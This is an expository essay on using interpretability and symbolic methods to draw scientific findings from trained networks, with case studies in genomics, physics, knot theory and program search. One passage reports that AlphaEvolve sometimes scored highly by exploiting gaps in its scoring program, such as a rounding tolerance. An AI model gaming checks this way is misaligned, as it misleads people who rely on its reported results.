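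Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, does for genomes roughly what ESM-2 does for proteins. Its training data cover all domains of life, from bacteria to humans. Goodfire, which helped interpret the model, reports finding features in it related to sequence, structure and function. Goodfire also found that the model's representations of different species reflect the tree of life, the branching pattern of descent that biologists have worked out from fossils, anatomy and DNA.

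These results are rediscoveries, and like the probes for king safety in AlphaZero, they show that the tools recover real structure from the model. ESM-2 had no list of binding sites to learn from, so it must have learned regularities in the sequences that reveal them.

The usual way of checking features, like automatic labelling, favours rediscovery. Researchers compare the places where a feature is active with a database of known sites, and a feature that matches none of them gets no credit. But in biology, an experiment can show whether the mismatches are errors or discoveries. If a feature for binding sites is also active where no binding site has been recorded, a biologist can alter the protein there and measure whether it still binds.

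Genetic variants provide many predictions that need this kind of test. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic used the features of a genome model to predict which variants cause disease, covering all 4.2 million in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their effects on health. Goodfire reports leading accuracy on 839,000 of them, which is evidence that the method works on variants with an agreed answer. The predictions for the other 3.4 million or so include many new claims, which will remain unconfirmed until someone observes enough patients or does an experiment.

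Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*", and that researchers should build models to learn mechanisms from the start. They say a model can predict well without containing the real mechanism, and cite single-cell models that seem to have learned which genes are active together but not which genes control which. Their warning is fair for any feature that nobody has tested. But BPNet is a counterexample to the stronger claim that explanations must be built in during training. Its developers trained it only to predict, then extracted a rule and found that the rule held in cells.

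### Counting the discoveries

Rediscoveries and new claims are easy to confuse, because companies and researchers often report them together. The cases described here divide as follows.

| Model | Known biology it recovered | New claim | Test of the new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPNet | DNA motifs | How neighbouring motifs affect binding | Gene editing in cells |
| Antibiotic networks | – | A class of compounds active against MRSA | Bacteria and infected mice |
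| Pleiades | Typical fragment lengths | Region-specific lengths indicate Alzheimer's | 25 people; laboratory work under way |
| ESM-2 | Binding sites, structural patterns | None in the studies that Posner and colleagues describe | – |
| Evo 2 | The tree of life, features of genomes | None in Goodfire's summary | – |

Two models led to new claims that passed a laboratory test, one led to a new claim with only statistical support, and two have so far mainly recovered known biology. These are only five cases, chosen partly because the two successes are well known, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often the approach works. Neither success came from a foundation model or a sparse autoencoder. If the Alzheimer's result holds up in a larger trial, it would be the first success among these cases to come from either.

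The two successful claims also identified something researchers could change in an experiment. Avsec and colleagues could edit a motif and see whether a protein still bound, and Wong and colleagues could give a compound to an infected mouse. The Alzheimer's claim identifies only something to measure, the length of DNA fragments. A larger trial could establish that this measurement identifies patients, but short fragments in the blood are probably a by-product of the disease, so altering them would reveal little about its cause. To find the cause, biologists would need a hypothesis about which cells are dying, or which enzymes are cutting the DNA differently, and the 11 measurements only suggest where in the genome to start looking.

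## Turning what a network has learned into equations, conjectures and programs

Testing the claim that came out of the Alzheimer's classifier requires a trial with many more patients. Other kinds of result are easier to check. Anyone can compare an equation with new measurements, try to prove or refute a conjecture, or run a program and inspect its output, all without trusting the network that led to the result.

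These forms are also short and exact. People can disagree about which positions a label like "attack on the king" covers, but a formula gives a definite answer for every input. Scientists can combine a formula with others and work out its consequences, which they cannot do with a list of weights.

### Fitting a formula to one part of a network

Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits data. A program builds candidate formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition, keeps those that are accurate and simple, and alters them to make new ones. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with the length of the formula. Ten symbols can form 10²⁰ strings of length 20.

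Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search for formulas smaller by first training a neural network and then fitting formulas to its parts, a method called symbolic distillation. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions, and finding either one means trying a billion formulas. Searching for both at once means trying every pair, or 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network has a separate part for each function, researchers can fit a formula to each part separately and try only two billion formulas.

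For moving particles, they used a graph network. One part of it takes two particles and computes a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and another part turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. This matches the structure of Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. Messages take the place of forces, but the network could still learn messages that represent something else.

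Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under known forces and measured how well the true forces accounted for the network's messages. With 100 numbers per message, r² was never above 0.04. When they allowed only as many numbers as the simulated space had dimensions, r² was at least 0.94 in all eight simulations. A penalty on large messages worked almost perfectly in six simulations but failed in the two with charged particles. So a network with the right overall structure can still spread a force across its activations in a way that no simple formula captures.

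In a three-dimensional simulation of an inverse-square force, the search produced

message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes, m₂ is a mass and r is the distance between the particles. Dividing a distance by r³ gives a force that weakens with the square of r. The two constants show that the message measures this force along a tilted axis.

The search returns several formulas of different lengths. To choose one, the researchers divided the drop in the logarithm of the error from each formula to the next by the added complexity, and took the formula with the highest score. Suppose formulas with 5, 9 and 15 symbols have errors of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.048. Going from 5 to 9 symbols gives a score of ln(0.5/0.05)/4 ≈ 0.58, and going from 9 to 15 gives ln(0.05/0.048)/6 ≈ 0.007, so they would choose the formula with 9 symbols.

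They also tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, they used nearby clumps to predict how dense each clump's surroundings are. The new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand. Some of this improvement may come from flexibility, because the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three.

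In a further, more convincing test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of cases, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula of the same form.

| | Error on the training cases | Error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on the training cases but much more accurate on cases unlike them. Simplifying the network therefore removed some of what it had learned that applied only to the training data. The researchers left most of the formula's physical meaning for later study, so the formula describes the simulation compactly but does not fully explain it.

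### Recovering gravitation from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 30 years of orbits of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their graph network had one adjustable number for each body, which could act as its mass. After training it to predict accelerations, they tested more than 100 million formulas against the part that handles pairs of bodies. The best-scoring one was

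**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

which is Newton's law of gravitation. The bold letters stand for quantities with a direction.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift after several months. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average, and refitting them with the formula reduced the error to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

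Much of Newton's mechanics was built into the network before training began. The network divided the total interaction on each body by that body's adjustable number, following Newton's second law, and made the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, following the third. It used only relative positions, and random rotations during training taught it that no direction is special. The researchers also gave the formula search the distance r as an input and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The system still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues say that the rediscovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

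The data also helped, because they already followed the law closely. They came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates orbits from a model of gravity fitted to observations, so the study was closer to a test on simulated data than to Newton's situation. Structure matters even with good data. A study that Posner and colleagues cite found that networks without it can predict orbits accurately and still not contain Newton's law.

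### New physics in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an ionised gas containing charged dust, like the material in Saturn's rings. For *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues suspended 9 to 18 tiny plastic spheres in an ionised gas and filmed them in three dimensions. They trained three small networks together, one for the force between two particles, one for forces from the surroundings and one for drag. According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the team needed more than a year of weekly discussions to settle on this structure.

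The networks predicted accelerations with an r² above 0.99 on new data. But an error in one network could cancel an error in another, so a correct total does not show that each part is correct. The researchers therefore calculated the particles' masses twice, once from the drag and once from the forces between particles, and the results agreed.

They did not search for a new formula. Instead, they fitted the force that the network had learned to a standard one,

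force = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ),

where ρ is the horizontal distance between two particles, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades. In the usual theory, λ depends only on the plasma, and a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, or equivalently to the cube root of its mass. In the experiments, λ was larger for larger particles and differed between pairs by almost a factor of three. The charge grew as the mass to the power p, with p between 0.30 and 0.80 and higher at higher gas pressure. For a particle with eight times the mass of another, the usual theory predicts twice the charge, while p = 0.8 gives more than five times.

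To check that their method had not created these departures, Yu and colleagues applied it to simulated particles that obeyed the usual assumptions, and it recovered those assumptions correctly. The physical explanation is less settled. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate, but they should push p below one third. The standard formula also fits the learned force imperfectly because it leaves out the wake of ions behind each particle, and λ may partly reflect those wakes. Earlier experiments had reported that λ grows with particle size. The trend with pressure was measured at only three pressures.

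Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) calls the results new physics and reports that the journal PNAS gave the study one of its six annual Cozzarelli Prizes. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the study made precise measurements showing where a simplified theory fails. People supplied the equation, and the network's force curve was clean enough to show that the equation's constants did not behave as expected.

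### From a prediction about knots to a theorem

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its volume is one of these invariants. Few results connected the algebraic invariants with the geometric ones.

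Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that there were more connections and trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%. Its errors were never larger than 2, which is the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even. The signature was evidently related to the geometric invariants, but nobody could yet say how.

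To find out which inputs mattered, the team used gradient attribution, as Goodfire later did with Pleiades. For each input x, they averaged |∂L/∂x|, where L is the network's loss. Three of the most important inputs, a length λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, describe the shape of a tube-like surface around the knot. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the plasma formula.) A second network given only these three numbers did about as well as the first.

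The mathematicians then combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²,

where Re(μ) is the real part of μ. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a knot known as 12a52, with λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i. Its slope is 27.7228 × (−1.2838)/1.9129 ≈ −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice that is −16. For most knots, the slope is close to twice the signature in this way. A straight line that used the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything that the original network had found.

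The first conjecture was that the gap between the two has a limit that depends on the volume:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

Several large datasets supported this conjecture. The team then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids to look for counterexamples, and found some. Their proof shows how the conjecture fails. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction, giving them q full twists together changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q. The gap therefore grows with q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. As with the cyclic attack in Go, the exceptions were cases that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

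The corrected version adds the injectivity radius, which roughly measures the narrowest part of the space around the knot:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

The mathematicians proved that some constant c makes this true for every hyperbolic knot. They know that c is at least 0.234 and suspect that 0.3 is enough. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory until then.

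People and software divided the work as follows.

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choose the signature and about a dozen geometric invariants | Mathematicians |
| Calculate them for millions of knots | Conventional software |
| Show that geometry predicts the signature | Neural network |
| Narrow the inputs to three | Attribution applied to the network |
| Define the slope and propose the first bound | Mathematicians |
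| Find counterexamples and correct the bound | Mathematicians, using conventional software |
| Prove the theorem | Mathematicians |

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the network contributed little and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, since the problem had only a dozen inputs and millions of examples, and the final relationship is simple. He may be right, although he did not test it. A plain linear regression on the original inputs could not have expressed the slope, which divides by |μ|², but a more flexible standard method might well have picked out the same three numbers. His objection concerns the choice of tool, and the team still used a fitted model to learn something that nobody had noticed in a well-studied field.

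Davis gives the network more credit in the same team's second case. Under a 40-year-old conjecture, a certain polynomial attached to a pair of permutations depends only on the shape of a graph. These graphs can have 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to develop a feel for them. A network learned to predict the polynomial's coefficients, and attribution showed that edges of one type, called extremal reflections, appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that mattered to its predictions. The network had not been given the edge types, and the mathematicians had not expected this one to stand out. The finding led them to a way of splitting each graph in two, and they proved that at least one such split gives the polynomial through a simple formula. They conjecture that every such split works, which a computer has confirmed for about three million graphs. A proof would settle the original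 conjecture for these permutations.

### Searching for programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, searches for computer code. People write a program that scores solutions, and a solver with one function left for the system to write. The system prompts a language model with a few of the best versions of that function so far, and the model writes another. The scoring program runs it, and the system keeps it if it scores well. The language model's weights stay fixed, so any progress is in the code, which people can read.

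One of the problems FunSearch worked on resembles the card game Set. Each card has four attributes with three possible values, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if, for each attribute, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With eight attributes there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. This is easy to check, because for any two cards, exactly one third card completes a set. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is never in the collection.

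By reading the code, the researchers found a symmetry they had not known about in a related problem, which mathematicians use to build large collections for many attributes. A program for the version with 12 coordinates treated them as four groups of three, and rotating the three coordinates within any group left the solution unchanged. The researchers then searched only for solutions with symmetries of this kind, which made larger problems manageable. The first program raised the best proven lower limit on how fast the collections grow with each added attribute from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202.

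This symmetry fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, since people took it from a machine's solution and used it on new problems. But there is no reason to think the symmetry was already in the language model. It came from trial and error guided by a reliable score. FunSearch is therefore better evidence that machines can generate ideas people can use than that trained networks already contain such ideas.

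AlphaEvolve, a successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying it out. When mathematicians, including Terence Tao, later tried the system on dozens of other problems, it sometimes got high scores by exploiting gaps in the scoring program, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. People therefore have to get the scoring program right, even though they can ignore how the language model works.

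Some successful programs are not worth reading. A program that prints a list of numbers, or runs a long search to find them, shows little more than that a solution exists. A program that builds solutions of every size is more likely to contain a general idea.

### What these methods can miss

The choice of operations limits which formulas a search can find. Lemos and colleagues allowed only the four operations of arithmetic, which is enough for gravitation. The same search could only have approximated the force between dust particles, which fades exponentially. Some researchers instead supply a list of candidate terms and look for the few that describe the data best. This method cannot find a term that is missing from the list, but Vinuesa and colleagues note that it needs relatively little data and has led to new models of turbulence and plasmas.

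The choice of variables matters even more. The mathematicians selected the knot invariants, and if they had left out λ, attribution could not have led them to the slope. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that major discoveries have often followed a change of coordinates; Copernicus, for example, put the Sun at the centre before Kepler found his laws. They suggest using autoencoders to learn coordinates from raw data. Given a video of a swinging pendulum, an autoencoder can compress each moment into two numbers that correspond to the pendulum's angle and speed. People recognise these because physics already uses them. In an unfamiliar system, the learned coordinates might have no name, and an equation written in them would be exact but hard to understand.

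Many formulas can also fit the same data. Suppose a force follows 1/r², but all the measurements lie between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. The formula 3 − 2r stays within about 3% of the true values there, so if the data are slightly noisy, a search might well select it because it is simple. At r = 2, the true value is 0.25 but the formula gives −1, which turns attraction into repulsion. A single measurement far outside the original range would help much more than additional ones within it.

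In the solar-system study, a longer formula predicted the orbits exactly as well as Newton's law, but the researchers preferred the shorter one because their scoring rule favors simpler formulas. They acknowledge that other rules are possible and say the search produces a few candidates for scientists to test. A formula that fits a network closely could reproduce the network's mistakes, so Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the original data.

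## When a model predicts well without holding the underlying law

Refitting a formula to the original data can correct small errors, but it cannot supply a law the network never learned. Interpretability can find only what a model contains, and a model may predict accurately without containing the law that produced its data. This is the main reason Posner and colleagues doubt that researchers can extract explanations from finished models. If they are right, better tools for reading networks would not help much.

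In the early 17th century, for example, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

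### Training a network on orbits

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an r² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

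Vafa and colleagues studied what the network had learned by looking at how it generalises from a few examples. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a learner settles on reveals its assumptions.

The researchers also studied a simpler case, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" end in the same place, so a network that keeps track of position should treat them alike. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a few labelled sequences. They then checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that end in the same place. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next step, but it scored only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect consistency. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

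A test with the board game Othello suggests that networks instead learn only what their prediction task requires. The researchers took networks trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones.

For orbits, the network should keep track of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit network, each on 100 values of a different simple function of these quantities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different orbits and different predictions for very similar ones.

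### The force laws that came out

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. In five samples of the predictions, the search found the following formulas instead.

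| Sample | Formula for the force | Contains the distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | No |

The examples were enough to find the right law. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that takes the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

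Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the samples are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the formula changes from one draw to the next, it is most likely because no short formula fits the predictions.

The training data may explain why the network did not learn the force. The simulation leaves out the weak pull between planets, so every orbit in it is an exact ellipse. Kepler's rules predict such orbits as well as Newton's law does, so learning the law would not have improved the network's predictions. The team also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got equally poor results, but two bodies on their own also move in ellipses. Real planets disturb one another's orbits, and astronomers found Neptune in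 1846 from its effect on Uranus. Learning about forces would improve a network's predictions more if it were trained on strongly disturbed orbits.

Large language models, by contrast, have training data that contain Newton's law many times over. Vafa and colleagues tested whether such models apply the law when nobody mentions it. They gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt placed the sun at the origin but called the force only an "outcome".

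Newton's law makes this task easy. In the researchers' printed prompt, one known outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, at a point whose squared distance from the sun is about 728. The masses stay constant, so the outcome multiplied by the squared distance should be about 0.0212 throughout the orbit. At the last point the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

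Most of the models' answers were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old. The test shows that a model can have a law in its training data and still fail to use it where it applies.

### Whether the network lacked the law or the test erased it

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to the bins. At the start of training, a transformer treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than two random words, and it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the bins, r² was only 0.86. They argue that a network with such imprecise coordinates cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them. However, later layers might represent the coordinates more precisely, since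 the network's predictions were very accurate.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on a simpler problem, one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and used exact coordinates instead of bins. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
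| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network given 100 past positions seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, while the network given two calculates the force. The first predicted better but represented the force less well, so someone who chose between them by accuracy would have picked the one less useful for learning about gravity. They could still have learned from it that orbits are elliptical, which was a major discovery in Kepler's time.

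Two successive positions were enough because they give the planet's velocity, and the only other thing needed to predict the next position is how the sun's pull changes that velocity. The researchers knew this because they already knew Newtonian mechanics. In an unfamiliar field, nobody could be sure which restriction to impose.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suggest instead that the network had learned about the force and that fine-tuning erased this knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. In 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations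 of speed and distance but left its representation of mass intact.

Internò and colleagues attribute the failure to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass. This could explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star. But Vafa and colleagues report that the fine-tuned network also failed on the 10,000 other solar systems, whose stars had many different masses.

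A correlation of 0.91 also does not show that the network contains Newton's law. The probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average, and the formula extracted from them is 1/r² plus an unexplained remainder. As with the chess probes, the network may not use what the probe can read. Both teams could therefore be right. The activations may contain most of the information needed to calculate the force, while the network relies on something else when it has to generalise from a few examples.

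People who hope to learn from a network may only need it to contain the information. But Internò and colleagues knew which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues call the need for such guidance a limitation of their own probes, and say that extracting simple laws from general-purpose models without it remains an open problem.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look more knowledgeable than it is. In a simulated supernova, the correlation between the frozen networks' readings and the internal energy of the gas was about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict internal energy during the test.

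The problem extends beyond orbits. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system. Pretraining, larger networks and more complex data improved some results, but did not reliably help under conditions unlike those in training. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "even for something like basic mechanics" there seems to be a long way to go.

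### Genes that are active together

Cell biology has no complete law to compare a model with, but researchers can check a model's predictions by experiment. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists would like to use such models to find out which genes regulate which. They can examine attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another. Strong attention between two genes might mean that one regulates the other.

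A model might link two genes only because they tend to be active together. If gene A switches on both B and C, then B and C are active in the same cells, and a model can predict either from the other, although neither affects the other. Switching off A would silence both, while switching off B would leave C as it was. A model trained only on undisturbed cells can predict well without distinguishing this case from one in which B controls C.

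*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared attention in both models with experiments that disturb genes. The attention patterns contain some biology, with early layers reflecting which proteins interact and late layers reflecting gene regulation. However, this did not help predict the effects of disturbing a gene. Links between genes, whether taken from attention or from plain correlation, reached an AUROC of 0.70, while simple baselines that consider genes individually reached 0.81 to 0.88. Such baselines may do well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Removing the attention components linked to regulation did not make the model perform worse, so it apparently did not depend on them.

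Attention is only one part of a transformer, so knowledge of gene regulation could be stored elsewhere. Another study that Posner and colleagues cite is more troubling because it tested the models' predictions instead of examining their internals. It found that single-cell foundation models predicted the effects of disturbing genes no better than simpler methods did. A model that had learned which genes control which should have had an advantage.

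### Real patterns and artefacts

In these studies, researchers knew what kind of knowledge they were looking for. A feature that predicts well but makes no sense to anyone is harder to interpret. It could be a real pattern that people have missed, or an artefact that the measurement process added to the data. The feature's strangeness does not show which it is, because both can look equally strange.

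Scientists faced this problem long before neural networks. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson noticed a faint hiss in a radio antenna in New Jersey. It might have come from New York City, or from the droppings of pigeons nesting in the antenna. They cleaned out the droppings, pointed the antenna in different directions and listened at different times of year, but the hiss stayed the same. It turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe.

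Researchers can treat a feature in a network the same way, by changing one part of the measuring process at a time. That process includes the network itself and the tool used to study it.

| Possible source of the feature | What to change | Sign of an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, or the way staff collect the data | Measure the same patients or samples with different equipment | The feature changes with the equipment |
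| One particular network | Train a network of a different design | The feature does not appear in the new network |
| The interpretability tool | Refit the tool, or use another | The feature disappears |

Changing the equipment is usually the most expensive test, because it requires new measurements, but it is also the hardest to replace with another test. If all the scans of sick patients come from one machine, every network trained on them may learn to recognise that machine, and every interpretability tool may find that same feature.

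Whether something is an artefact also depends on the question. Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact to someone studying the landscape, but it can show where the sun was. The same is true of what the X-ray models detect, if they recognise race from the machine's settings. People can learn from an artefact once they know its source, but it may mislead them if they attribute it to the wrong one.

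### What turns a feature into a finding

A feature that survives these tests is still not a scientific finding. Four further checks strengthen the case:

1. The feature drives the model's output, so that changing it changes the prediction.
2. It predicts the outcome in independent data.
3. Changing the corresponding thing in the world changes the outcome.
4. Someone knows the mechanism that connects the two.

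Checking whether a feature drives the output tells us only about the model. The attention components that Kendiukhov removed failed this check, but a claim based on a feature that fails can still be true. If the 11 measurements from the Alzheimer's study identified patients in a large trial, they would make a useful test even if Pleiades relied on something else and had only inspired the finding.

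Independent data can rule out a coincidence, but the models that predict race from X-rays passed this check while nobody knew what they were detecting. An experiment in the world can also separate causes from things that merely accompany them. In the three-gene example, B predicts C in any number of new cells, and only switching B off reveals that it has no effect on C. Changing the feature for gene B inside the network would show only what the model would predict. Avsec and colleagues experimented on cells by editing the motifs they had identified with BPNet. Where experiments are impossible, as with stars, scientists have to rely on natural changes and on predictions for conditions nobody has yet observed.

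A finding can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Knowing the mechanism helps people predict where a result will stop holding, which matters most for a rule taken from a model trained on only some of the possible conditions.

Researchers often check only whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models. In 56% of them, the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness. The survey paper argues that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient.

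They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 59% wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in their data. The most common way to check an explanation, used by 44%, was to compare it with expert knowledge, which favours rediscoveries over new findings. The same share reported difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

### Building models out of mechanisms

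To change how models learn, Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models", which would consist of explicit variables and a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism has slots for certain types of variable and a function that connects them. Gravitation, for instance, could have slots for two masses and the distance between them, and would output a force. The same mechanism would describe the Earth and the Moon, or Jupiter and one of its moons, with different values in the slots.

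In simplified form, training would minimise

Ω_p + Ω_c + Σ L(e),

where L(e) is the prediction error in one environment e, such as a single solar system. Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c penalises a model that does not reuse its mechanisms across environments. Ordinary training focuses on prediction error. A model with a separate law for each solar system could make that error very small, but here it would pay a large penalty in the other two terms.

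The penalties are needed because infinitely many sets of variables can fit the same observations equally well. They impose a preference for simplicity and reuse, which is meant to select the useful sets. If a domain has no simple mechanisms, this preference could lead to a model that is simple but wrong.

Posner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built a complete model of this kind. They compare ten existing methods on six properties it would need, and none has more than four. COMET, for example, learns a library of modules that compete to explain how objects interact. It can adapt to a new environment by updating only the relevant modules, but it handles only interactions between pairs and does not yet scale. SPARTAN identifies which objects influence one another by limiting the network's attention to a few connections. They credit only SPARTAN with a clear path to larger models,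 and note that the same technique has simplified the internal circuits of networks with up to seven billion parameters. None of the examples they describe has led to a new scientific finding.

The graph network that rediscovered gravitation is better evidence that structure helps. Researchers had first built Newton's laws of motion into it. Vafa and colleagues think building in such knowledge is a promising way to improve foundation models. But in this case the researchers had to know much of the answer before they began.

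Researchers who interpret trained models can reply that this knowledge is missing in the fields where discoveries are most needed. BPNet led to a tested rule without it. Internò and colleagues argue more generally that a network that predicts well tends to represent the physics in a readable form. In a simulation of turbulent gas, they recovered the relation E ≈ 1.48P between internal energy and pressure, where the true constant is 1.5. This result supports their argument only modestly, because pressure was one of the network's inputs and the relation rescales it. Posner and colleagues themselves accept that sufficiently capable predictive models might acquire some of the properties they want through scale alone.

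A mechanistic world model would also need interpretation. It would learn its own types of variable, without labels such as "mass" or "velocity", and people would have to work out what each one stands for. They could use probes to match the variables to known quantities in a familiar field, but in an unfamiliar one they would again face a concept without a name. The model would at least show which mechanisms use that concept.

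## Asking the system to explain what it knows

AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations, so people have to infer its reasons from its games or its activations. A language model can answer questions, so if it had learned a regularity that people have missed, asking might be the easiest way to find it. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some form of asking the model what it thinks as the most common way to investigate what a model has learned.

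Asking a model what it knows could make probes and sparse autoencoders unnecessary, but only if the model can put its knowledge into words and its training rewards accurate answers over convincing ones.

### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) makes an optimistic case for using conversation to understand language models. In agentic interpretability, as the paper defines it, the model takes the initiative over many turns, keeps track of what its user knows, and uses that to help the user understand the model. Keeping track can be as simple as remembering that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or it can involve an explicit chart of what the user understands and where they are confused.

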